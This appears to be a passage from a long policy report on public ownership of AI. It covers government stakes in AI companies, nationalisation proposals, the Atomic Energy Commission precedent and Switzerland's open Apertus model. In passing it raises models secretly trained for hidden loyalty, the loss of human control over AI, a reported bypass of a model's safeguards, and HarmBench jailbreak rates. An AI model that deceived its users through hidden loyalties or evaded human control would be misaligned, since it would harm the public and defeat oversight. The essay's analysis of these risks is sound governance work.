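Valuations have risen since then. OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars in October, and Anthropic listed in November at roughly 1.5 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. A 5 per cent stake in both companies would be worth 145 billion dollars, or about 425 dollars a person, and would pay each person about 21 dollars a year. Even a 5 per cent stake in every company the Sanders bill covers would pay each person only about 100 dollars a year.

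Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of 14 billion dollars for 2026, so the company is unlikely to pay dividends soon. The fund could instead raise money by selling a twentieth of its holding each year. Once the shares were trading, investors could easily absorb these sales, which would be only a quarter of one per cent of the company, but the value of the fund's holding would shrink unless the share price kept rising.

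If the shares carried no votes, the public would get only this money. The fund could not elect a director, oppose a merger or ask the company to delay a dangerous model, and it would learn no more about the company's plans than any other outsider. The shares would therefore not address Furendal's worry about the power of private AI companies.

The stake would also add little to the revenue the government already collects. Federal tax takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits. A 5 per cent shareholder is entitled to a twentieth of the remaining 79 per cent, or about 4 per cent of the total, and only when the company pays it out. Such a small income does reduce the danger that a government will stop depending on its taxpayers, since a yearly payout of about 2 billion dollars from OpenAI would equal only about 0.04 per cent of federal revenue.

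### When the regulator owns shares

The American government already regulates AI companies and buys from them. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, and the government let it restore access at the end of the month. An unnamed source told CNN that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model to partners the government had approved. If the government had owned 5 per cent of both companies, each of these decisions would have affected the value of its own shares.

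Even a small stake could be a strong temptation. Axios points out that 2 per cent of a company worth 3 trillion dollars is 60 billion dollars. Tad DeHaven, the Cato Institute analyst who also criticised Sanders's bill, compares a government that owns shares in companies to a referee with a personal stake in the teams (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*).

Under OpenAI's reported plan, the government would own the same share of every leading developer, so it would have less reason to favour one over another but some reason to protect them all from newcomers. Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that it is unclear whether younger laboratories would be included. Cheap Chinese models, which already worry the American companies, would also threaten the government's investment.

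A small shareholding could change a government's behaviour, even though the government already has a larger claim on profits through tax, probably for political reasons. Few people notice a small change in corporate tax receipts, but anyone can look up a share price, and Trump regularly boasts about how Intel's shares have risen since the government acquired its stake. A president who has made a share price part of his record will be reluctant to approve a safety rule that might lower it.

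### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, he announced that the government would take about a tenth of the company. The 8.9 billion dollars it paid came from existing funding. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), 5.7 billion was grants awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and 3.2 billion came from a separate programme called Secure Enclave. In return the government received 433.3 million shares as a passive stake (Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*).

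This was arguably a better deal for taxpayers than a grant without shares. By April 2026 the holding was worth 36 billion dollars, a paper gain of 27 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The gain is about 80 dollars for every American, but the government would have to sell the shares before anyone could spend it.

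Intel's board does not seem to have felt free to refuse. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers made public in a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The papers give only Intel's side of the conversation, and the full meeting notes remain under seal.

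The pressure on Intel came before the government owned any shares, so a rule against voting the shares would not have prevented it. The government had leverage because it had promised Intel money and not yet paid it.

At U.S. Steel, the government gained its influence after receiving its golden share, through the veto that the share carries. The company gave the government the share to win approval for a merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The veto covers plant closures, among other decisions, which is how the administration kept open the Illinois plant that R Street described. The golden share gave the government much more control than the Intel agreement did, even though the Intel shares are worth billions. A similar share in an AI company could cover the sale of the company or the export of its model weights, for example. Deutscher reports that it is unclear whether officials would ask for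 one.

The government used powers it already had to obtain its shares in Intel and U.S. Steel. This suggests that a regulator may use its position to acquire shares. Critics of public ownership usually raise a different risk, that owning shares will corrupt the regulator. Nvidia will be a test, because the government has no comparable grants to convert into shares, though it does decide which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. Trump also personally lobbied for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in November, and Primack thinks this gives the president another kind of leverage.

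### Keeping the owner apart from the regulator

Kalash would deal with this conflict by putting the shares in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises similarly recommend that a government keep its role as owner clearly separate from its role as regulator, and leave the running of a company to its board. The guidelines concern companies that a state controls, so a 5 per cent holding would probably fall outside them, but the reasoning also applies to smaller stakes.

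American practice is very different from this. The Commerce Department, which acquired the Intel shares, also imposed and then lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models. DeHaven says Congress did not approve the administration's investments, which he calls "completely improvised". The Cato Institute counted roughly 20 such holdings in June and 41 by December. Some Democrats have asked for documents about several of the deals, and DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate further.

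A separate fund would be an improvement, because the officials who decide on export licences would no longer manage the shares, and the fund's managers could not threaten to refuse a company a licence. But the president would still be in charge of both the fund and the licensing officials. After *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably dismiss the head of any fund in the executive branch, and he would not need inside information to know that a strict new rule might reduce the fund's value.

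OpenAI's April proposal contained a partial answer to this problem, perhaps by accident. A fund that owned a small part of the whole economy would gain little from favouring AI companies at the expense of others, such as publishers or hospitals. If the developers gave it 5 per cent of their shares, it could gradually sell most of them and buy shares in other kinds of companies. The public would then gain less if AI companies did far better than the rest of the economy.

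A firewall would also help to settle what the companies want in return for shares. One view, close to Schneier's suspicion about AI billionaires, is that the companies offer them in exchange for protection. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats OpenAI's paper as self-promotion by a company under pressure from rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Avcioglu reports that OpenAI made its 5 per cent offer while it was trying to ease political pressure in Washington.

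The timing doesn't entirely fit this view, since Altman approached the administration more than a year before the export controls and the Sanders bill. He may well believe in the idea and also see its advantages for OpenAI. But if a firewall kept the president and OpenAI's regulators from influencing the fund, the shares would not protect the company, and a company that offered them only for protection would lose interest. OpenAI's willingness to give shares to such a fund would therefore be better evidence of its motives than Altman's statements.

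### States that already own shares

Some foreign governments already have small stakes in American AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). Unnamed sources in the same report said MGX and other Emirati funds were discussing investing up to 10 billion dollars in OpenAI's next round, which would buy about 0.7 per cent of the company. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, owns shares in Anthropic.

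These holdings don't appear to have given ordinary Emiratis or Singaporeans a say in what the companies do. Hereditary rulers govern the United Arab Emirates, and the chairman of MGX is the president's brother and national security adviser. Singaporeans elect their government, and they benefit from GIC's success because investment returns pay for a good part of the government's budget. But they don't vote on what GIC buys or how it uses its shares.

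Neither government set up its funds to give citizens a voice, so they are hardly a fair test of a fund designed to do so. The University of California is perhaps a closer comparison for Americans. Its endowment fund also has a stake in OpenAI, and the state's elected governor appoints most of the university's governing board. Californians have gained no obvious influence over OpenAI through this stake. They have more influence through their legislature, which passed a safety law for frontier AI companies in 2025.

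## Turning AI companies into national laboratories

A government that owns shares in an AI company still leaves the company to build the models. Some writers want the state to take over that work too, as it did with nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AI would become too powerful for private companies to control. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think it may not be profitable enough to keep private companies in business. The journalist Spencer Ackerman distrusts the companies' owners in either case.

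### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. He expected a frightening event to change minds in Washington, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies. The companies would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

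He did not think the state would need legal title. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He admitted that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

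Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that no chief executive should command it. He also doubted that a private company could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence. Competing companies would find it hard to stop for three months when a safety test gave an unclear result, but a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to pause.

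His safeguards against the government itself were the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have lasted much longer than any AI company's special board. But he predicted in a footnote that AI would by then have replaced most of the companies' employees, so an executive who attempted a coup would not need their help. If AI could replace officers too, a president might not need generals' help either.

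So far, the politics have not gone as Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions, and the government had not started a project under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. His deadline has not yet passed, so he could still be right.

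The government could probably afford such a project. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that a national project could train a model using 3 × 10²⁹ computing operations by the end of 2027, instead of the end of the decade. That is 30,000 times the threshold in Senator Sanders's bill. The yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's budget was during the Apollo programme. Just pooling companies' existing computers would bring progress forward by about a year.

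### Taking over after a crash

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes that the government take over both companies if they fail as businesses and run them as public agencies. Schneier and Sanders think the companies may fail even though many people find their products useful. They point out that a new model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, and that Chinese and open-source developers give away models nearly as good.

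The proposal would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, and the computers would become a utility like the water supply, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. The laboratories would train only on properly licensed data, carry no advertising and stop pursuing AGI. They would also save money and energy by ending the competition in which each company trains ever larger models to impress investors.

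The plan is consistent with the same two writers' warning that owning half of the AI companies would make the government want higher profits. A public laboratory has no share price, so the plan removes most of that temptation. It also avoids much of the worry about free income, because Congress would fund the laboratory with taxpayers' money every year, and the government would need taxpayers as much as before. But the government would own models that could do the work of its officials.

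Anthropic's stock market listing in November suggests that the markets have not rejected the companies yet, although Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) took OpenAI's decision to postpone its own listing as a sign of weaker finances. The plan also has a gap. If AI becomes as powerful as Aschenbrenner expected, investors will presumably welcome it, and the condition for the government to step in will never be met.

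Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also begins with a crash, and argues that if taxpayers rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the public to take it without paying. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to attract investors, and Ackerman thinks either would disqualify the owners. This is a good argument for letting the public see inside the companies, but a weaker one for seizing them, since inspectors with a legal right of entry could answer the same question.

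Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, told readers who thought he was proposing a bailout that the owners of AI companies should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He had given more details a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. When the companies came to Washington for help, he wrote, the government could set contract prices just short of confiscation or put them into receivership, in which an official runs a failing company in place of its managers.

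Ackerman acknowledges the legal difficulties. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, and in 1953 Congress let the part of the act that allowed the president to requisition property expire. Ackerman hopes for inventive lawyers, compliant judges and, if necessary, a larger Supreme Court. Truman lost mainly because Congress hadn't authorized the seizure, so a new law would solve part of the problem. But Congress can't remove the government's constitutional duty to pay for property it takes. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* raises this objection to Sanders's bill, and it applies more clearly to Ackerman's plan, which can't be described as a tax.

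Ackerman's plan is also in tension with its purpose. He wants ordinary people to take power back from a few billionaires, but would do it with emergency powers that belong to the president, and he imagines the military in operational control of the data centres. He is thinking of a future socialist government, but whoever won the next election would inherit the same powers.

### How a national laboratory works

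Schneier and Sanders's model gives Congress a larger role. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. At 16 of them, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment but hires a contractor to run the lab, usually a university, a company or a partnership. The contractor employs the scientists and manages their daily work. The department sets the goals and checks the results, and Congress approves the funding each year. If the department is unhappy with a contractor, it can hire another and keep most of the staff and all of the equipment in place.

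In an AI laboratory of this kind, the state would own the model weights and the computers. It would also decide the laboratory's purpose, though the contractor would make many technical decisions. Schneier and Sanders go further in wanting government agencies with civil-service pay, whereas a contractor's employees are not civil servants and can earn more.

They use "democratic control" chiefly to mean that Congress would oversee the work and that the models would be open and transparent. Users and voters would have no direct vote on what the laboratory built. Americans control most of their government this way, and it would certainly give them more control than they have over OpenAI now. But members of Congress can only oversee what they know about, and they depend on the agency to tell them.

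### Control without a takeover

The government may get most of what it wants without owning a laboratory. The Cairo Review predicts that soft nationalisation will advance in stages. The government would begin by requiring reports and safety tests, and later require companies to get permission for large training runs or risky releases. It would then bring them into classified projects and give them priority for chips and electricity. It would seriously consider a takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

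The US government has already taken some steps in this direction. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers share their safety-test results. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to new models before their release. The Pentagon has also threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to allow some of the military uses the Pentagon wanted. The Cairo Review lists events that could push the government further, including a Chinese breakthrough, officials learning too late about a big training run, and the armed forces coming to depend on the models.

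The Defense Production Act might give the US government nearly as much control over frontier AI as nationalization would. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials and services. If he reserved enough of the advanced chips for a government project, nobody else in the country could train a frontier model, even though the AI companies would still belong to their shareholders.

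On the evidence so far, soft nationalisation is a better forecast than Aschenbrenner's merger. But it is less reassuring than it sounds to people who fear a takeover, because a state could gain nearly the same powers with much less argument about how it may use them. Nationalisation needs an act of Congress, which would be debated in public and could forbid particular uses of the models, while soft nationalisation works through contracts and orders that few people outside the government ever read.

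### What the government would be buying

OpenAI and Anthropic were together valued at about 2.9 trillion dollars in October and November 2026. Paying their owners that much would take more than half of a year's federal revenue, or about 8,500 dollars per American. Schneier and Sanders's plan would cost far less, because shares in a bankrupt company are worth little. But the companies have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing. A bankruptcy court could release them from many of those contracts, but the cloud providers would then bear the losses and might ask the government for help.

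Owners might welcome a takeover. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to favour government involvement because it could relieve them of legal liabilities such as copyright claims (reported by Il Foglio). Karp has his own interests here, and neither company has asked for nationalisation. Sam Altman said that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that this seemed unlikely (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). A law nationalising the companies would have to specify who pays the copyright claims.

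The government could also pay for a company and then lose the people who make it valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, says nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, so a few researchers with the right experience can decide whether a company leads or falls behind. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Many of the best researchers are already rich, and they care more about the purpose of their work than about another million dollars.

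He imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove safeguards from a model. Anthropic complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important people resign within a month. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer easily pay for its computers. The government rescues it and adds security clearances and paperwork, which slow the work further. Eventually the government controls a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

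The story is invented, and it assumes a single hostile takeover with competitors ready to hire everyone who leaves. If the government nationalised all the leading American companies at once, researchers would have fewer places to go. Many might also stay for a project they believed in, as scientists did on the wartime bomb project. But civil-service pay would make it much harder to keep them. Most federal salaries are capped just below 200,000 dollars a year, while Meta has offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions. The government could at least pay more by using a contractor, as the existing laboratories do.

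Even if everyone stayed, the models would soon be out of date. jhallard expects a model that the government obtains to fall behind the best ones within three months. A federal agency usually starts preparing its budget request more than a year before it gets the money, so by the time Congress had paid for one model, private companies or Chinese laboratories might have released several better ones. Schneier and Sanders could answer that a public laboratory doesn't need the best model, because a slightly older one can still translate a letter or help a doctor. That is true for most public services, but it doesn't help someone who wants the state to control the most dangerous models, because private companies or Chinese laboratories would have those.

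### The Atomic Energy Commission

The closest American precedent for a state monopoly on advanced AI is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president nominated the commission's five members and the Senate confirmed them. The commission owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Congress did not have to buy out a trillion-dollar industry, however, because the army had built the bomb with public money.

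Civilian control made a difference at first. When the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman left them with the commission, although later presidents gradually gave most of them to the military. Los Alamos lost many scientists after the war, but it recovered and had a hydrogen bomb ready to test in 1952. It did not have to compete with private companies to build one.

Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". On paper, this was about as strong as congressional oversight gets, but the committee's leading members were enthusiasts for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and they urged the commission on more often than they restrained it.

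The decision to build the hydrogen bomb shows how little the public could contribute. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers and three of its five members opposed a crash programme. Truman overruled them in January 1950. An elected president made the decision, and the experts were free to disagree with him. But they argued almost entirely in secret, and most voters heard of the question only because a senator let it slip on television.

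Secrecy also hid what the government did to its own citizens. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in 1995 that federal agencies had sponsored nearly 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. Others were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and later the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium and seem to have told almost none of them what it was.

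The army began the plutonium injections during the war, but the commission helped conceal them. In April 1947 one of its officials ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Those reasons had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. The commission also wrote rules that year requiring patients' consent, but the advisory committee found little sign that it had told most researchers about them. The press began naming the patients only in 1993, nearly two decades after Congress abolished the commission.

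Uranium miners fared worse than most of the experimental subjects. The advisory committee found that at least several hundred miners had died of lung cancer from radon, a radioactive gas that better ventilation would have reduced. Officials had known of the danger since the early years of mining. For a long time the commission was the only buyer of the uranium, yet it maintained that it had no authority over safety in the mines.

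After 1954 the commission had to promote private nuclear power stations and also decide whether they were safe. In the 1960s it commissioned a study of what a serious reactor accident might do. The results were worse than an earlier study's, and the commission did not release them until 1973. By then some of its researchers had testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems in its reactors. Critics no longer trusted the commission's judgement, and supporters of nuclear power wanted a regulator that people would believe. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate agency. Three years later Congress abolished the Joint Committee as well.

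A public AI laboratory would need an outside regulator from the start, because its managers would have the same reasons to play down bad test results. But separating the two would help less than it did in 1974, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the heads of both.

Schneier and Sanders want openness, the obvious remedy for the commission's secrecy, while Aschenbrenner wants a project closed enough to keep out Chinese spies. A government could publish a laboratory's budget, its rules and many of its test results while keeping the weights secret. But officials would decide which results were too dangerous to publish, and they may use that discretion as officials did in the 1947 order.

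### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's case for a single project is partly about spies and partly about mistakes. Suppose that each company building very advanced AI has a chance p of losing control of it disastrously, and that the companies' mistakes are independent. With n companies, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, four companies together have a chance of about 19 per cent, while a single project has a chance of 5 per cent. The actual difference would be smaller, because the companies use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes. One careful company might also find a way to control its systems and share it with the others. Even so, a government with one project has fewer mistakes to prevent.

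In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues weighed this against the dangers. They agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but think regulation could achieve much of that too. They are less sure about China, which might respond by speeding up its own work. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help but would be a far more attractive target.

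They worry most about power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise to notice its abuses, and no commercial reason to offer its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. A small group might more easily train the models to be secretly loyal to it while appearing to serve everyone. A well-designed project could have strict limits on its powers and let many companies sell access to its models, but the government could later abandon these arrangements. Companies have a continuing incentive to sell good products, because they lose customers if they stop.

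The Cairo Review describes a case from June 2026 in which Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic thought the problem was minor. Whoever was right, the warning came from another company, and a single national project would have fewer outsiders who could give such a warning.

Staff at a national AI laboratory would also find it harder to object. A researcher who dislikes what Anthropic is doing can now resign and work for a competitor. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war and later advised against the hydrogen bomb. He could still teach and write about physics, but he could no longer work on nuclear weapons for the government. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

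Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though the researchers stress how uncertain they are. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more worried about AI escaping human control, but they don't favour a national project either, even though it would give one government the most control over AI. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious people as low under a national project and high under a lightly regulated industry. But they rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases, and think a national project makes war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely. They would prefer an international agreement to halt the most advanced work. These ratings are only the researchers' judgements.

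Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests a compromise modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead the project and run it day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions. An American president couldn't dismiss those countries' representatives. The representatives might well block him from using the project against their own countries, but they would have less reason to object if he used it against Americans.

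## A public model beside private ones: Switzerland's Apertus

A government can also build its own AI model and leave private companies in business. Switzerland did this in September 2025, when two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model named after the Latin word for "open". Anyone can download, run and change it. Apertus cost far less than American AI companies' models and is much weaker.

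### How the Swiss built it

The supercomputing centre gave the project its most expensive ingredient, time on a computer called Alps. According to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips and ranks among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world. The team used it to train a small model with 8 billion weights and a large one with 70 billion. They estimate that 4,096 chips could repeat the large model's training in about 90 days. If each chip cost 2.50 dollars an hour to rent, which is a rough guess at the market price, the computing would come to about 22 million dollars:

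4,096 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 8.8 million chip-hours

8.8 million × $2.50 ≈ $22 million

This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the small model.

Both models learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI developers not to collect their pages. Developers who respect these requests usually check for them only when they collect a page. The Swiss team also applied the requests in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web. This removed 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest, according to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), a talk by one of the project's leaders.

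The team also made it hard for Apertus to reproduce its training texts. A language model learns by predicting the next token and being corrected. The team left out the correction for about one token in fifty, so Apertus could not learn long passages word for word. In tests, this worked even for texts repeated 128 times in training. These measures answer part of Senator Sanders's complaint that AI companies use people's work without permission, but writers who have never heard of robots.txt haven't given permission by not using it.

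Meta and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models but not the training data. The Swiss team published its weights, code and tests, along with versions of the model from different stages of training and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

### Who chose its values

To define a good answer on controversial subjects, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, which draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. One article requires an AI to leave final decisions to humans and not to seek power. The team used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate sample answers from 1 to 9 on how well they matched the charter, and then trained Apertus to favour the kind of answer that scored well.

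The team asked 163 Swiss residents to rate and rank articles it had already written for the charter. On average, 97 per cent of those who had an opinion on an article agreed with it. This is weak evidence of public consent, because the sample was small and few people would object to an article requiring clear and accurate answers. Schlag describes the charter as the team's "current view" of how AI should behave, which seems fair. The team said it would open the charter to wider participation.

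### How good it is

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for the large Apertus model, OLMo 2 (from the American non-profit Ai2, which also publishes its data) and Meta's Llama 3.3.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
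| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 |

Apertus did better on multilingual tests. Before its final training, the large model outscored every rival on one of them, XCOPA, which tests everyday reasoning. But Llama, which was not a frontier model either, did better on knowledge of Switzerland. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

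In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can interpret images and sound and reason through a problem before answering. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report better scores on nearly every test, and the small model now follows instructions better than all the models they compared it with. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights. Swissinfo reports that the large model remains well behind others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

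People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but a download doesn't show that anyone uses it. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 organisations or projects that use it. The canton of Ticino translates official documents with a version of the small model that Artificialy adapted (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). A Basel news site uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves (CSCS (2026)). The Zurich agency Liip tested it for answering residents' questions about the city but has not yet used it for clients, because its answers strayed too far from the sources.

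### Why it gives the state less power than a takeover

The Swiss government has no monopoly on AI, unlike a government that had nationalised the leading AI companies. People who dislike Apertus can use ChatGPT or a Chinese model, and if officials made Apertus worse or more intrusive, most of its users could switch within a day.

Apertus is free, so it earns the state no income and leaves the government dependent on taxpayers, as Schneier and Sanders's proposed laboratory would. Officials can use it to do some of their work, but they could have bought a model from a private company or downloaded Llama instead.

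Open weights add a further check. Suppose a minister ordered the developers to remove reports of a scandal from the training data. Journalists could look for the missing articles in the published data, and researchers could compare how the old and new versions answered the same questions. The minister could not recall the old version from people who had already downloaded it, whereas a private company that changes a closed model can withdraw the old one.

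Open weights also protect privacy, provided people run the model themselves. Schlag warns that whoever runs a model for you can see everything you tell it. This applies to the state as much as to OpenAI. Most people don't own a computer powerful enough for the large Apertus model, so they rely on a host. Hosts include Amazon; Public AI, a non-profit that offers free access; and Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss government.

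These protections work best for people who choose to use Apertus. Ticino's migration office uses it to translate personal documents, and an immigrant whose papers are mistranslated cannot ask for a different office. Because Apertus is open, her lawyer can download and test it, which would be impossible with a closed model. But the canton uses an adapted version, so the test would prove little unless the canton released that version too. A police force could likewise adapt an open model for surveillance without publishing its version.

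### What openness does not provide

Outsiders can inspect Apertus, but they have no vote on what goes into the next version. They can make their own version, as AI Singapore did for the languages of Southeast Asia. That option is useful to an organisation with engineers and computers, but of little use to a voter who thinks the charter is wrong. Swiss voters have influence through the parliament that funds the universities, much as they did before Apertus existed.

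Inspection also has limits. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its 70 billion numbers, so researchers mostly have to test its behaviour. They could miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances, and a developer who wanted to hide such a bias would know which tests to expect.

Openness doesn't prevent misuse either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues admit that anyone with the weights can train away the model's safeguards, so they tried to remove toxic and private material before training began. They left it to the companies that deploy the model to defend against users who try to trick it. On HarmBench, which tests whether models can be made to give harmful answers, the large Apertus model gave such answers 32 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the European model EuroLLM 22B and 39 per cent for Llama 3.3. People must agree to an acceptable-use policy to download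 version 1.5, but this will not deter a criminal. For now the danger is limited mainly because Apertus is not very capable.

### A public option for larger countries

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wanted the United States to build a public model long before they proposed taking over bankrupt AI companies. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), they argue that people will soon confide in AI systems as they would in a butler, but that the systems will secretly work for the companies that made them. A public model could serve its users instead, and small businesses could build on it. The government would not need to make chips or own data centres, but it should not just buy a model from a private company, because it would then know little about how the company had trained it.

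The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, made a similar case in a 2024 white paper. The group wants AI that is open to everyone, accountable to the public, and permanently a public good. Published weights meet the last condition better than a promise does, since OpenAI began as a non-profit that intended to share its work but later kept the weights of its leading models private.

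In June 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein also proposed a government-built model, according to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), which argues against the idea. The free-market economist Jeremy Nighohossian, who wrote the article, thinks a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. He argues that the state would have to bid against the richest companies in history for chips and engineers. He also expects politicians to fight over where to put the data centres and to add conditions to the project, such as using only union labour or American equipment.

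Apertus is a partial answer to all of this. It was old-fashioned when it appeared, but good enough for Ticino's translators. The team trained it on a computer the state already had, as the United States could do at its national laboratories. Many of its developers were academics, who accept lower pay for interesting work that they can publish. Some will presumably leave for private companies, though Schlag counts training the next generation among the reasons for the project. Other projects can't use the computer time that Apertus uses, and Swissinfo reports some debate over how much of the country's public computing it takes up.

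Another objection to building a public model is that a government could adapt Llama or Qwen, which are better and cost nothing. AI Singapore, which has adapted several models, says it chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what a model was trained on. A country that relies on Meta or Alibaba also has no assurance that they will keep publishing new models. These are good reasons to have at least one public model somewhere, but they don't show that every country needs its own.

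Nighohossian's most serious objection concerns bias. A public model's designers must decide which sources to trust, and he expects their choice to depend on who is in power. Schneier and Sanders want the programme to have "political oversight" and to rely on experts in federal agencies, so a president with the power to dismiss the heads of those agencies could easily influence it. Publishing the data would make a biased model easier to expose, but many people would keep using it. The Swiss arrangement is safer because the universities have legal autonomy and no minister wrote the charter. Congress could copy this by giving the money to several universities, although a hostile administration could still threaten their other funding.

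### Whether it could be a counterweight

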